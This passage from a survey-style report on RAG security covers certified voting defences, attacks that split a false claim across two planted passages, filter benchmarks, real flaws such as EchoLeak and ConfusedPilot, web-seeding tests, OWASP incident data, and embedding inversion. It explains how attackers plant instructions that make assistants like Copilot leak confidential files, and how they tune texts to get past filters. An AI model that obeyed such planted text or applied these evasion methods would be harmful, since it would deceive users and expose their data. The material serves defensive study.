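Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts the keywords from each answer, keeps those that occur in enough answers, and has the language model write a final answer from these keywords alone. For short answers, a keyword must occur in at least a fifth of the answers that aren't abstentions, but never needs to occur in more than three. This version therefore drops a false keyword that comes from a single planted passage if all ten passages produce an answer, but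 keeps it if only five do.

The researchers calculated certified accuracy, the share of test questions the system would answer correctly whatever an attacker put in one of the ten retrieved passages. On multiple-choice questions, it was 69% with Llama 2 7B and 71% with Mistral 7B. On short-answer questions, it was 26% to 38%, because the keyword method and a related one leave more uncertainty about how the system would answer under attack.

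Certified accuracy is a lower limit, and accuracy was higher under real attacks. Under the PoisonedRAG attack, Mistral with the keyword version of the defence answered 72% of RealtimeQA questions correctly, compared with 16% without a defence. The attack's success rate fell from 80% to 15%.

Estimates differ on how much the defence slows answers and changes accuracy. Xiang and colleagues report that answers took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long and that accuracy usually changed little when there was no attack. In tests by Yang and colleagues, 100 questions took 25 minutes instead of 3.4, more than seven times as long, while TrustRAG took 17 minutes. Choudhary and colleagues found that the keyword version lowered Mistral's accuracy on RealtimeQA from 72% to 56%, whereas Xiang and colleagues had found a slight rise from 69% to 71%. Operators would have to measure the effects on speed and accuracy on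 their own systems.

With GPT-4o, the strongest language model that Choudhary and colleagues tested, RobustRAG defended against PoisonedRAG better than their attention filter did, giving more correct answers and fewer false ones on all three question sets.

### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee holds only if the top-k contains no more planted passages than the operator assumed. With five of ten passages corrupted, certified accuracy is zero. An attacker who plants many texts, or alters the retriever, can exceed any such limit. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the attack tuned to the reranker filled about four of the five places, too many for the guarantee to apply, and RobustRAG lowered the attack's success rate only from 72.2% to 69.2%.

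RobustRAG also requires a corpus that contains the right answer several times. In earlier tests of single planted documents, most questions had fewer than three relevant passages in the top five. If only one genuine passage answers the question, a single planted text produces a tie. RobustRAG therefore suits web search, where many pages repeat the same fact, better than a company archive where only one document states the policy.

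Each passage must be able to answer the question by itself. A question such as "In which country was the founder of this company born?" may need one passage for the founder's name and another for the birthplace, and answers generated separately from each passage can't connect the two. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones but leave this to future work.

The vote protects the answer that the genuine passages support, which may be wrong. If seven of them repeat an outdated figure, the system will reliably give that figure. Calculating certified accuracy also requires clean passages and a known correct answer, which researchers have for a test set but an operator doesn't have for each new question.

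### False claims split between passages

Many filters look for a passage that contains the false answer. In *InceptionRAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that splits a false conclusion between two passages. Neither passage states it, but a language model that receives both can infer it.

They tested this attack and PoisonedRAG against five filters, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the language model and two planted texts among ten retrieved passages. One filter was the attention filter by Choudhary and colleagues. FilterRAG looks for an unusual density of keywords, MIS looks for passages that contradict one another, and RAGForensics uses a language model to identify malicious passages. RAGDefender also removes suspicious passages before the model answers. The table gives attack success rates.

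| Filter | PoisonedRAG, Natural Questions | Split claim, Natural Questions | PoisonedRAG, HotpotQA | Split claim, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 88% | 76% | 90% |
| Attention filter | 17% | 72% | 49% | 75% |
| MIS | 20% | 57% | 65% | 79% |
| RAGForensics | 9% | 48% | 13% | 51% |
| FilterRAG | 3% | 41% | 12% | 15% |
| RAGDefender | 1% | 29% | 13% | 24% |

Every filter was more effective against PoisonedRAG than against the split-claim attack. The two most effective filters, FilterRAG and RAGDefender, also reduced the split-claim attack's success considerably, especially on HotpotQA. But attack success rates don't show how many of the remaining answers were correct, and a filter that removes many genuine passages could also lower these rates.

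The attention filter was also much weaker here than in its developers' tests. One likely reason is that those tests had only one planted passage among ten, whereas here there were two. When two planted passages share the model's attention, neither stands out as much.

Answering from each passage separately blocks a false claim split between passages, because the two halves never appear in the same prompt. When Zhang and colleagues took a majority vote over the separate answers, attack success fell on every question set. Accuracy without an attack fell markedly on HotpotQA, because its genuine questions also require facts from several passages and the defence keeps those apart too.

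### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

After a user reports a false answer, the operator will want to find the passage that caused it, delete it, and look for others by the same author. This requires a record of the passages the system retrieved. The most direct method is to leave out one passage at a time, ask the question again, and see whether the answer changes.

Removing each passage in turn and rerunning the system takes ten extra runs for ten passages. This test fails if two planted texts make the same claim, since removing either one leaves the other in place. Testing every pair takes another 45 runs, and testing every combination takes 1,023 in total. Calculating attention takes less computation and can help choose which passages to test first, but Choudhary and colleagues caution that attention doesn't measure a passage's causal influence on the answer.

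RAGForensics was developed to trace planted texts, but Zhang and colleagues used it as a filter before the model answered. PoisonedRAG's success fell to 9% on Natural Questions and 13% on HotpotQA. Split claims still succeeded about half the time, probably because each passage looks harmless to a model searching for the false answer. The table above gives some idea of how well RAGForensics recognises planted texts, but it doesn't show how accurate the method would be in an investigation that starts from a known false answer.

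Tracing also depends on someone noticing the error, which is hard to do from an answer's tone. In He's thesis, poisoning lowered accuracy by 21.6 percentage points, but the share of strongly assertive answers fell by only 4.3 points. When a user does report a mistake, the cause may be an outdated document or a misreading by the language model, so an operator could spend much of the time investigating errors that no attacker caused.

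### Attackers who know the defence

Xiang and colleagues warn that stronger attacks have disproved the claims made for many earlier defences in AI security. Their own guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows the whole system, including the defence and the user's question, as long as the number of planted passages stays within the limit.

Choudhary and colleagues attacked their own filter with texts tuned to produce the false answer while spreading attention more evenly. These texts succeeded for up to 35% of questions, or seven of the 20 tried in a set. The researchers tried so few because tuning took up to 10,000 seconds, almost three hours, for one question. The attacker also needed the language model's weights and the exact text of the other retrieved passages.

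The split-claim attack can get past the same filter with fewer resources. If the filter blocks a false answer, the attacker tries other wordings, using up to 25 queries per question. By adapting to the defence in this way, the attacker achieves a 72% success rate on Natural Questions without access to the language model's weights. However, the attacker must see the system's responses and replace the planted texts between attempts, which is easier on a public website than in a company's files.

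The rerankers also faced an informed attacker, since one version of the attack was tuned to their weights. In He's thesis, an attacker who knew about the defence gained nothing, perhaps because a system that refuses most poisoned questions leaves little to gain. The main tests of TrustRAG and RevPRAG used attacks designed without those defences in mind. Their results are good evidence that the defences work against an attacker who copies a published method, but weaker evidence that they work against one who studies the system first.

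### Do stronger language models resist better?

The evidence doesn't show that more capable language models are consistently better at resisting a poisoned passage that contradicts the others. In the tests by Choudhary and colleagues, with one PoisonedRAG text among ten passages and no defence, the attack succeeded against GPT-4o on 25% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 10% to 30% for four models with seven or eight billion parameters. GPT-4o had the lowest rate of the five on Natural Questions, at 5%, but the second highest on RealtimeQA, at 27%.

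Splitting a false claim across two passages worked better against larger models. On Natural Questions, the attack by Zhang and colleagues succeeded for 88% of questions with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 46% with Llama 2 7B. They suggest that small models often fail to combine the passages, while larger ones combine them and reach the false conclusion. The models also differ in age and training, so size may not be the only cause. But the explanation fits how the attack works, and developers are unlikely to give up models' ability to connect facts from different documents.

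All of these models are much less capable than the best current ones, but the newer models in the earlier poisoning experiments also gave mixed results.

Better reasoning can help a model spot an implausible claim or a passage that contradicts itself, but it can't settle every conflict. If one passage puts parental leave at 80 working days, another puts it at 8, and nothing else in the prompt is relevant, the model has no basis for choosing between them. It would need information from outside the two passages, such as which one came from the personnel department.

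## What has been observed in deployed systems

The attacks described so far took place in systems that researchers had set up. Evidence about deployed products comes from security researchers who found flaws in them, from people who published test pages for web-searching assistants to find, and from databases of reported incidents. In most well-documented cases, the person who planted the text was running a test.

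### Flaws in workplace assistants

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their company's emails, chats and files. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) showed that someone who can add a document to those files can corrupt the answers. In the paper's scenario, an employee with few access rights writes a document that contains false sales figures and a statement that it overrides all other documents. When a manager asks about sales, Copilot may retrieve this document and answer from it. The name refers to a "confused deputy", a program that is tricked into misusing its authority by someone who lacks that authority.

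One flaw leaked secret data through a cache, a temporary store of retrieved text. A cached passage can remain after its source document is deleted, so the deleted text may still appear in answers for a time.

The ConfusedPilot attack requires only basic access to a company's systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New ConfusedPilot Attack Targets AI Systems with Data Poisoning*. The article also reports that 65% of Fortune 500 companies were adopting RAG or planning to, but this is a poor measure of exposure because it includes companies that did not yet have a RAG system. The researchers demonstrated the attack but did not identify any victims. Microsoft can repair a cache, but it cannot patch Copilot to stop reading documents that colleagues share, because Copilot is designed to read them.

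An outsider can add text to the same corpus by sending an email. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, Michael Bargury of the company Zenity showed that one email could make Copilot give an attacker's bank details to an employee who asked for a supplier's.

In June 2025, Aim Security's research team, Aim Labs, disclosed a more serious flaw called EchoLeak. An outsider sends an employee an email with instructions for Copilot, worded as if they were meant for the employee. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, the retriever fetches the email together with confidential files, even if the employee never opened the email. The language model follows the instructions and puts confidential text into the web address of an image. The employee's browser sends that text to the attacker when it tries to load the image.

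The retriever placed the attacker's text and the confidential text in the same prompt. Filtering by access rights would not have prevented this, since the employee was allowed to read both. The attacker also had to get the email into the top-k results without knowing what the employee would ask. Aim Labs did this with a technique it called "RAG spraying", which uses a long email covering many common office subjects, such as onboarding and leave. Once the email is split into passages, one of them is likely to be similar to whatever the employee asks.

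Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on its own servers about five months after Aim Labs reported it. The company said the flaw had affected no customers.

Other products have had similar flaws. In August 2024, the security company PromptArmor reported that Slack's AI assistant searched every public channel in a workspace, including those the user had never joined. An attacker with an account could post instructions in their own channel, and the assistant would retrieve them alongside another user's private messages. Slack issued a patch and said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. In December 2025, Noma Security reported a flaw in Google's Gemini Enterprise that let an attacker put instructions in a shared document, an email or a calendar invitation. Google changed how the assistant works with its retrieval and indexing systems.

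A vendor's statement that it knows of no victims is stronger evidence that there were none when the attack leaks data than when it only changes an answer, as in ConfusedPilot. A leak involves a request to an outside server, which may appear in a log, but a false sales figure leaves no such trace.

### Test pages on the open web

When an assistant searches the web, anyone with a website can try to add to its corpus. In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain described spending 20 minutes on an article for his own site that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and cited a championship that doesn't exist. Within a day, ChatGPT, Google's AI search summaries and the Gemini app were repeating his ranking, but Anthropic's Claude was not.

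Germain had picked a subject nobody else had written about, so his trial shows how easily one page can fill a gap. It's weak evidence about false claims that have to compete with established sources.

In December 2025, Mateusz Makosiewicz of Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing tools, tested how AI products handle conflicting sources. He invented a maker of luxury paperweights, built a website for it, and asked eight AI products 56 questions about it. He then published three conflicting false accounts of the company on other sites, and a page on the company's site that denied the rumours. Several of the products, including Gemini and Perplexity, repeated details from the false accounts, while ChatGPT mostly relied on the company's denials. Makosiewicz concluded that AI products tend to favour the most detailed story.

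Many of his questions contained a false premise, which makes errors more likely. The company's "official" answers were also invented, so no assistant could check either version against independent reporting. A real company with years of press coverage would be harder to misrepresent, though a new or obscure one might not be.

Some trials skip the search and give the system a page directly. In December 2024, The Guardian gave ChatGPT's search tool the address of a fake product page for a camera. Hidden text on the page made the tool's assessment positive even when the page also contained negative reviews. This tested how the language model handled a page it was told to read, but a search might never have found that page.

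Sellers have a motive to manipulate AI search assistants. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, used web pages to make Bing's and Perplexity's search assistants recommend particular products more often. They describe a prisoner's dilemma in which each seller gains by manipulating the assistant, but if all sellers do it, the recommendations get worse for everybody.

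None of these trials can show how often attacks on web-searching assistants succeed in general. They cover few questions, and journalists are unlikely to report a test page that had no effect. The products also change often, so nobody can repeat a trial under the same conditions.

### The Pravda network

The most disputed case that wasn't a test is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin posts in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a research group that studies disinformation, estimated that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year. Few people visit the sites, and the group suggested that the intended audience might be AI systems, a tactic it called "LLM grooming".

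In a March 2025 audit, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It put each claim to every chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request for text promoting it. About a third of the 450 responses repeated the claim, 48% debunked it, and 18% gave no answer. Fifty-six responses linked to articles from the network.

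The links are better evidence of retrieval than the repeated claims are. Around 151 responses repeated a false claim, but only 56 responses linked to the network, so at least 95 repeated a claim without linking to it. In those cases, the chatbots may have learned the claim in training or found it elsewhere, since the network mostly republishes other people's material. The audit had no comparison group of similar false claims that the network hadn't spread, so it can't show how many of the errors the network caused.

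NewsGuard's argument that the seeding was deliberate rests partly on the Pravda sites' large output and small readership. NewsGuard also quoted John Mark Dougan, an American who produces pro-Russian propaganda from Moscow, as saying in January 2025 that spreading Russian narratives could change AI worldwide. The quotation is good evidence that propagandists have had the idea, but it doesn't show who planned the Pravda sites or whether the plan worked.

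Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed the seeding account in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, and found that 5% of the responses repeated disinformation and 8% referred to a Pravda site. In most of those cases, the chatbot warned that the source was unverified or disputed. The references mainly concerned narrow subjects that reliable outlets had hardly covered, a kind of gap that researchers call a data void.

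Much of the difference between the two results may come from the questions, because two of NewsGuard's three phrasings invite a false answer. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London research organisation, found in October 2025 that wording had a similar effect. It asked four chatbots 300 questions about the war in Ukraine, and 18% of the responses cited sources linked to the Russian state. The share was about a tenth for neutral questions and about a quarter for questions written to elicit a pro-Russian answer. However, this count includes well-known state outlets, which a chatbot may reasonably cite for the Russian government's position.

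The two explanations are compatible. On a neglected subject, a propaganda page can reach the top-k just by being about that subject, and a network that publishes millions of articles will have pages on many neglected subjects, whether or not anyone planned it. The evidence best supports the modest claim that Pravda pages reach answers mainly when few other pages cover the subject. The owners' intentions matter to governments deciding how to respond, but they don't change the retrieval problem for an assistant's operator.

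Web search may also explain a wider change in NewsGuard's August audits of ten chatbots. The share of responses that repeated a false claim about the news rose from 18% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, while the share that gave no answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard partly blames live web search, which lets chatbots answer questions they used to decline but exposes them to unreliable pages. The remaining responses, which answered without repeating the claim, rose from 51% to 65%. Among answered questions alone, the share of false answers rose from 26% to 35%, a much smaller increase than the near doubling across all responses.

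### OWASP's incident data

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance, ranks the ten main security risks of applications built on language models. Earlier editions of the ranking were based only on practitioners' judgment. The August 2026 edition was also based on records of what had gone wrong in practice (OWASP, 2026).

According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Automated classifiers then sorted the 6,639 records that had enough detail. The practitioners' vote counts for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incident data for one-quarter, so that a single unusual year can't override the vote.

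Vector and embedding weaknesses, the class closest to retrieval security, ranked ninth in the 2026 OWASP LLM Top 10. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) notes that the class was eighth in the previous edition and that its scope hasn't changed. The one-place drop is weak evidence about the risk itself. Misinformation and unbounded consumption (uncontrolled use of computing resources) moved above it, and improper output handling moved below it. Its order relative to the other six classes stayed the same.

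OWASP's announcement doesn't state how many incidents fell into this class. Ninth place could reflect almost none or a great many, because the rank also depends on a vote. For example, if the vote counted for 75% of a class's score and incidents for 25%, a class with 4 out of 10 for the vote and 0 for incidents would score 3 points. A class with 1 for the vote and 9 for incidents would also score 3.

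A count would also be hard to interpret, because the class covers more than poisoning. An SC Media article produced with OWASP includes poisoned search results, information extraction and poor data separation, which can, for example, let one customer of a shared system infer what is in another's documents. Respan (2026), a company that sells testing tools, adds embedding inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs a text from its vector.

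Meanwhile, many attacks on retrieval could fall under other classes:

| Event | OWASP classes that could cover it |
|---|---|
| A planted page changes a factual answer | Vector and embedding weaknesses; data and model poisoning; misinformation |
| A planted email makes an assistant leak files | Prompt injection; sensitive information disclosure |
| A company downloads an embedder with a backdoor | Supply chain; data and model poisoning |
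| A search returns another customer's documents | Vector and embedding weaknesses; sensitive information disclosure |

EchoLeak depended on retrieval, but it fits the second row better than any class named after vectors. A diagram in the OWASP document reflects this overlap. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), published on a Taiwanese technology site, explains that the diagram presents vector weaknesses mainly as making attacks that began elsewhere more damaging.

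Classification errors could badly distort the count for a small class. If the classifiers wrongly assigned 1% of the 6,639 records to vector weaknesses, that would add about 66 false entries, possibly more than the number of real ones.

The choice of databases also affects which cases are found. A vulnerability database records flaws in products, whether or not an attacker has used them. EchoLeak has an entry in the main public catalogue even though Microsoft reported no victims. A false passage in a company's own files isn't a flaw in a product, so it wouldn't normally get an entry even if it had misled hundreds of employees. The database of AI harms could include such a case, but only if someone noticed it and made it public.

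### Few reports and what they can mean

Prompt injection is an attack in which text in the prompt makes a model behave in ways the developer didn't intend. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners ranked it first, but that it would have missed the top ten on incident numbers alone. OWASP says this is because security teams work hard to prevent it, so fewer successful attacks reach the public databases. Invicti takes the low count as a sign that the defences are working.

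That may be right, but the count alone isn't enough to show it. An attack appears in a database only if someone attempts it, it succeeds, and somebody notices and reports it. The next table gives invented figures for three situations that each produce ten public reports, with the simplifying assumption that people notice only successful attacks.

| Situation | Attempts | Succeed | Noticed | Reported | Public reports | Successes nobody noticed |
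|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few attacks | 100 | 50% | 50% | 40% | 10 | 25 |
| Good defence | 10,000 | 0.5% | 50% | 40% | 10 | 25 |
| Poor detection | 10,000 | 50% | 0.5% | 40% | 10 | 4,975 |

OWASP's data give only the public reports. To tell the three situations apart, we would need at least one of the other columns.

*L'IA générative face aux attaques informatiques* (2026), a review of threats in 2025 by the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, states that the agency has learned of no incident in which an attacker tampered with a generative model's training data. Training data is separate from the corpus that a RAG system searches, so this isn't evidence that retrieval is safe. The review also says that attackers could inject false information when someone queries a model, in order to change the response, but it gives no example.

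In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported that 31 companies had put hidden instructions in "summarise with AI" buttons, telling the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. People do therefore attempt manipulation for profit, which counts against the idea that attacks are rare because nobody is interested. However, these attempts target the assistant's memory of its user, so they don't show how many people plant documents in a retrieval corpus.

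Good defence may explain why few leaks have been reported, since vendors have fixed the known routes. It's a less convincing explanation for the few reports of false answers from web-searching assistants, because Germain and Makosiewicz produced such answers on obscure subjects with little effort. Both knew which false claim to look for, whereas an ordinary user wouldn't and may never check the answer. Attacks of this kind therefore seem likely to go undetected, although that doesn't tell us how many there are. A better estimate would require researchers to search a sample of working corpora for planted texts, or operators to trace a sample of wrong answers back to the retrieved passages.

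## What organisations go by when they choose an embedding model

There is little public evidence about how organisations choose an embedder, and most of it consists of remarks by companies that sell AI products and people who run benchmarks. NVIDIA writes in an undated post for developers that many teams have no well-labelled test data of their own and rely instead on two public benchmarks, BEIR and the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB). *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) calls MTEB the de facto reference leaderboard and notes that new models are widely announced with an MTEB score. Both accounts are plausible, but neither shows how many organisations consult the leaderboard or how much it influences their choice.

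Some teams may never deliberately choose an embedding model. Software for building RAG systems can come with one already set, as NVIDIA's ChatRTX did, and a team that keeps the default also takes on its biases. When a team does choose a model, download counts don't show why it picked that one.

Practical requirements can rule out some models before anyone compares accuracy. A hospital that is not allowed to send patient records to another company needs a model it can run itself, and some downloadable models have licences that forbid commercial use. The ranking of models can also reverse from one group of languages to another, as Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues found in *MMTEB* (2025). On tasks in European languages, GritLM-7B, with about seven billion parameters, averaged 63.0 points and a model with 560 million parameters averaged 62.2. On tasks in Indian languages, the smaller model led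 by 70.2 to 60.2.

Price depends on the length of the vectors as well as the cost of computing them. At four bytes per number, the vectors for ten million passages take up about 41 gigabytes with 1,024 numbers each and 164 gigabytes with 4,096. *SHELF* (2026), a paper about a benchmark for bibliographic data, cites a comparison of 26 embedders in which the best overall scores were close together, but costs and strengths on particular tasks differed sharply. A cheaper model is therefore good value only if it does well on the buyer's task.

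### How MTEB calculates a score

Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues launched MTEB in 2022 with 58 tasks. Enevoldsen and colleagues, a group of volunteers from universities and companies, expanded it to more than 500 tasks in over 250 languages. The leaderboard ranks models on selections of these tasks. The current multilingual selection has 132 tasks, and the current English one, called English v2, has 41. English v2 is easily confused with MTEB v2, a new version of the testing software that MTEB (2025) announced in October 2025.

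Each type of task has its own measure. *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026) lists nDCG at 10 for retrieval and plain accuracy for classification, for example. The leaderboard then gives two averages:

$$\text{Mean (Task)}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}s_t,\qquad \text{Mean (Task Type)}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\frac{1}{T_c}\sum_{t\in c}s_t$$

Here *s*ₜ is the score on task *t*, *T* is the number of tasks, *C* is the number of task types, and *T*꜀ is the number of tasks of type *c*. The first average gives every task the same weight, and the second gives every type the same weight. Both combine measures that have little in common. According to the paper on model merging, such averages are also poorly suited to testing whether a difference between two models is statistically significant.

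The table shows the top four of the 12 models that Enevoldsen and colleagues tested on the multilingual selection. The ranking has changed since, but the results show how the calculation works.

| Model | Rank | Mean (Task) | Mean (Task Type) | Retrieval only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 1 | 63.2 | 62.1 | 57.1 |
| GritLM-7B | 2 | 60.9 | 60.1 | 58.3 |
| e5-mistral-7b-instruct | 3 | 60.3 | 59.9 | 55.8 |
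| multilingual-e5-large | 4 | 58.6 | 58.2 | 54.1 |

GritLM-7B was the best at retrieval but came second overall. Only 18 of the 132 tasks test ordinary retrieval, so retrieval makes up about 14% of the first average and 12.5% of the second. The others include sorting texts by topic, grouping similar texts and matching sentences with their translations. Someone choosing an embedder for a RAG system should therefore look at the retrieval column before the overall rank.

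The rank comes from a Borda count, not from either average. This voting method gives a model points on each task according to how many other models it beats. A model can therefore rank higher than one with a better average if it wins narrowly on many tasks and loses badly on a few. In the same test, multilingual-mpnet-base came sixth with an average of 52.0, ahead of multilingual-e5-small with 55.5.

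A published score also depends on running the model as its developers intended. The E5 models, for example, are designed for input with "query:" before each question and "passage:" before each passage. Chung, Kerboua and colleagues (2025) report in *Maintaining MTEB* that the BGE models scored markedly lower than their developers had stated until the testing software could add such prefixes. A team that leaves out the prefixes may get worse retrieval than the leaderboard score indicates.

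### Training on the test tasks

A developer can raise a model's score by training it on data from the same sources as the test tasks. Most public datasets have a training part and a test part, so a model can learn a dataset's style and subject without ever seeing a test question. Chung and colleagues, who maintain MTEB, measure this overlap with a zero-shot score:

$$z=1-\frac{n_{\text{train}}}{n_{\text{total}}}$$

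A model's zero-shot score is the percentage of a benchmark's datasets that it did not train on. The model e5-mistral-7b-instruct scores 95% on English v2 because it trained on two of the 41 tasks. Chung and colleagues found that the highest-ranking models on the older English benchmark had reached their scores by training on benchmark tasks. They add that models with lower scores might do better on unfamiliar data.

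The maintainers at first hid every model with a zero-shot score below 100% but still listed models whose developers had not disclosed their training data. Users objected that this penalised developers for being honest, and the leaderboard now displays the score instead. The score still depends on what developers disclose. In *MVEB* (2026), a video benchmark from the same family, 15 of 33 models had a disclosed overlap with at least one test task, and the developers of another seven gave too little detail to check. The score would also miss synthetic training data designed to resemble a test task.

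Enevoldsen and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by leaving MS MARCO and Natural Questions out of English v2, because developers often train on them. Three small English models did worse on the new version, probably because their training data included those two datasets.

A test that developers can't see is a stronger safeguard. Hugging Face's *Introducing RTEB* (2025) presented a retrieval benchmark with public and private datasets from fields such as law, finance and health care. Only the maintainers can test models on the private datasets. If a model does much worse on these than on the public ones, it has probably been fitted to public tests. Hugging Face reported a notable drop for some models. The secrecy is incomplete, though, because some of the private datasets come from published collections that developers might have used.

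Buyers currently can't make this comparison on the leaderboard. The maintainers have temporarily removed the column of private results, according to MTEB's *RTEB Multilingual* page. MTEB has also changed its code to base the ranks on the public tasks alone.

### How well benchmarks match an organisation's documents

Even an honestly obtained score can be a poor guide if the test documents are unlike the buyer's. *CustomIR* (2025) tested BGE-M3 on two parts of the same question set, one drawn from Wikipedia and the other from the internal emails of the energy company Enron. The model's nDCG at 10 was 0.93 on Wikipedia and 0.60 on the emails. The paper attributes the gap to the amount of Wikipedia text in the model's training data. Emails may also be harder to search because they are full of names and references that only the recipient would understand. In either case, a company that relied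 on the Wikipedia score would overestimate how well the model would search its own emails.

Specialist documents cause similar difficulties. In *TeleEmbedBench* (2026), a telecommunications benchmark, most of the eight embedders tested put the right passage first for fewer than half of the questions. *SHELF* also cites FinMTEB, a finance benchmark whose developers found that a model's general rank doesn't reliably predict its rank on finance tasks.

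Even the benchmark that Hugging Face designed for businesses has this weakness. About half of its datasets began as question-answering tests, in which the questions often share many words with the passages that answer them. This overlap favours keyword matching, as it favoured BM25 on SQuAD. An employee asking about a policy document they have never seen is less likely to use its wording.

The obvious remedy is to build a test set from the organisation's own questions and documents. *Do Static Embeddings Add Value to Hybrid Dutch Retrieval?* (2026) notes that such a collection can match the intended use closely but is expensive to build and hard to compare with published results. The difficulty of comparison matters little to an organisation choosing a model, because it only has to compare the candidates with one another. Cost is probably the main reason teams use public scores instead.

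### Scores for bias and resistance to poisoning

MTEB has no score for bias, which Chung and colleagues list as a limitation. Its retrieval tasks measure how well a model finds relevant passages in an ordinary corpus, not what happens after someone plants a text in it. A high-ranking model can therefore still have any of the skews in the earlier experiments. Kim and colleagues reversed an embedder's gender bias with almost no loss of accuracy.

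The comparisons that do cover these points are small. Fayyaz and colleagues' leaderboard, which covers surface preferences such as brevity, is the closest to a public ranking by bias. Dutta's comparison covers only racial bias in police document search. Jung and colleagues found that the success of a poisoning attack differed between three embedders, but the differences almost disappeared when a reranker processed the results. The attack then succeeded for 60% to 62% of questions with all three, perhaps because the embedder only had to get the planted text onto the reranker's longer list of candidates.

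That result suggests a buyer can't judge resistance to poisoning from the embedder alone. Resistance also depends on the rest of the system and on the attack, so the three embedders could rank differently under a different attack.

### Open or hosted models

An organisation can download an open model and run it on its own computers, or send its texts to a company that hosts a model. Public weights help attackers, though sometimes only a little, as PoisonedRAG showed. They also let an auditor repeat a test on the exact model in use. Auditors benefit more reliably than attackers, because a downloaded file stays the same until someone replaces it.

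Customers of a hosted model have to trust the provider to keep serving the same version. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that they make the same assumption for their leaderboard. If the provider changed the model without notice, last year's bias test might no longer apply. Worse, the new version would produce the vectors for questions, while the stored passages would still have vectors from the old one.

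Public results for hosted models can also be incomplete. *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (2026) had no scores for closed models on one large multilingual task, because sending more than 100,000 examples per language to the providers wasn't feasible.

A hosted model comes directly from its developer, which removes the risk of downloading a copy that a stranger has altered. But the provider receives every passage in the corpus and every question that users ask. The provider can also withdraw the model. A customer who kept only the passage vectors could then no longer search them, because no available model would produce matching vectors for new questions. With an open model, the customer can keep using the old file for as long as it runs.

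The case for an open model from a well-known developer seems stronger when the corpus is confidential or the organisation must audit it regularly. A small team with public documents may reasonably prefer to let a provider run the model.

### Why a switch means re-embedding the corpus

Vectors from different embedding models are not interchangeable. They often differ in length, and a dot product needs two vectors of equal length. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small produces 1,536 numbers by default, Mistral's mistral-embed produces 1,024, and the open model GTR-base produces 768.

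Equal length wouldn't be enough, because training arranges each model's space differently. Suppose a new embedder for the parental-leave example produces the same similarities between texts as the old one, but its whole space is rotated by 90 degrees.

| Text | Old vector | New vector | New question × new vector | New question × old vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.6, −0.8) | | |
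| A. Repeats the question | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.96 | −0.28 |
| B. Gives the answer | (1.0, 0.0) | (0.0, −1.0) | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| C. Canteen hours | (0.6, −0.8) | (−0.8, −0.6) | 0.00 | 1.00 |

If the company re-embeds all three passages, the scores stay the same. If it changes only the embedder that processes questions, the passage about the canteen comes first. Real embedders also differ in which texts they score as similar, so the effects of a mismatch would be less regular.

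The company therefore has to run every passage through the new model and rebuild the index, which it can do only if it still has the original texts. The computing took about 17 hours for Karpukhin and colleagues' Wikipedia passages, but it may be the smaller part of the work. The company also has to reset any similarity thresholds and repeat its tests for accuracy and bias, and it may need to run both indexes side by side until the new one is ready.

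*Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* draws on Yoon and Arik's Embedding-Converter, which translates vectors from one model's space into another's. The translation is approximate, so a company using it would still have to test whether the rankings had changed.

### Recovering text from stored vectors

Attackers can sometimes recover a text from its embedding, but some organisations treat embeddings as harmless because a list of numbers is unreadable. According to *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), Song and Raghunathan first showed that an attacker could recover many of a text's words, though not their order. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), John Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly in their best setting, using a method called vec2text.

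Vec2text uses two trained models to reconstruct text from a stolen vector. The first produces an initial guess at the text. The program embeds this guess, and the second model compares the result with the stolen vector and revises the wording. The program repeats the embedding and revision until the two vectors stop getting closer. The attacker needs the stolen vectors and a way to run the same embedder, which for a hosted model can be an ordinary customer account.

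*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) applied the method to one open and two commercial embedders. The test used 800 texts of each of five kinds, all 60 to 80 characters long, and allowed up to five revisions. The table gives the share of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitalisation and spaces at the start or end.

| | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
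|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers per vector | 768 | 1,024 | 1,536 |
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 31.6% | 47.4% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 18.5% | 24.5% |

Even when ordinary prose was not recovered exactly, the result was often close to the original in meaning. Short code snippets were harder to recover. The health-related texts were requests, such as questions about symptoms, not patient records, and their repetitive phrasing may have made them easier to guess.

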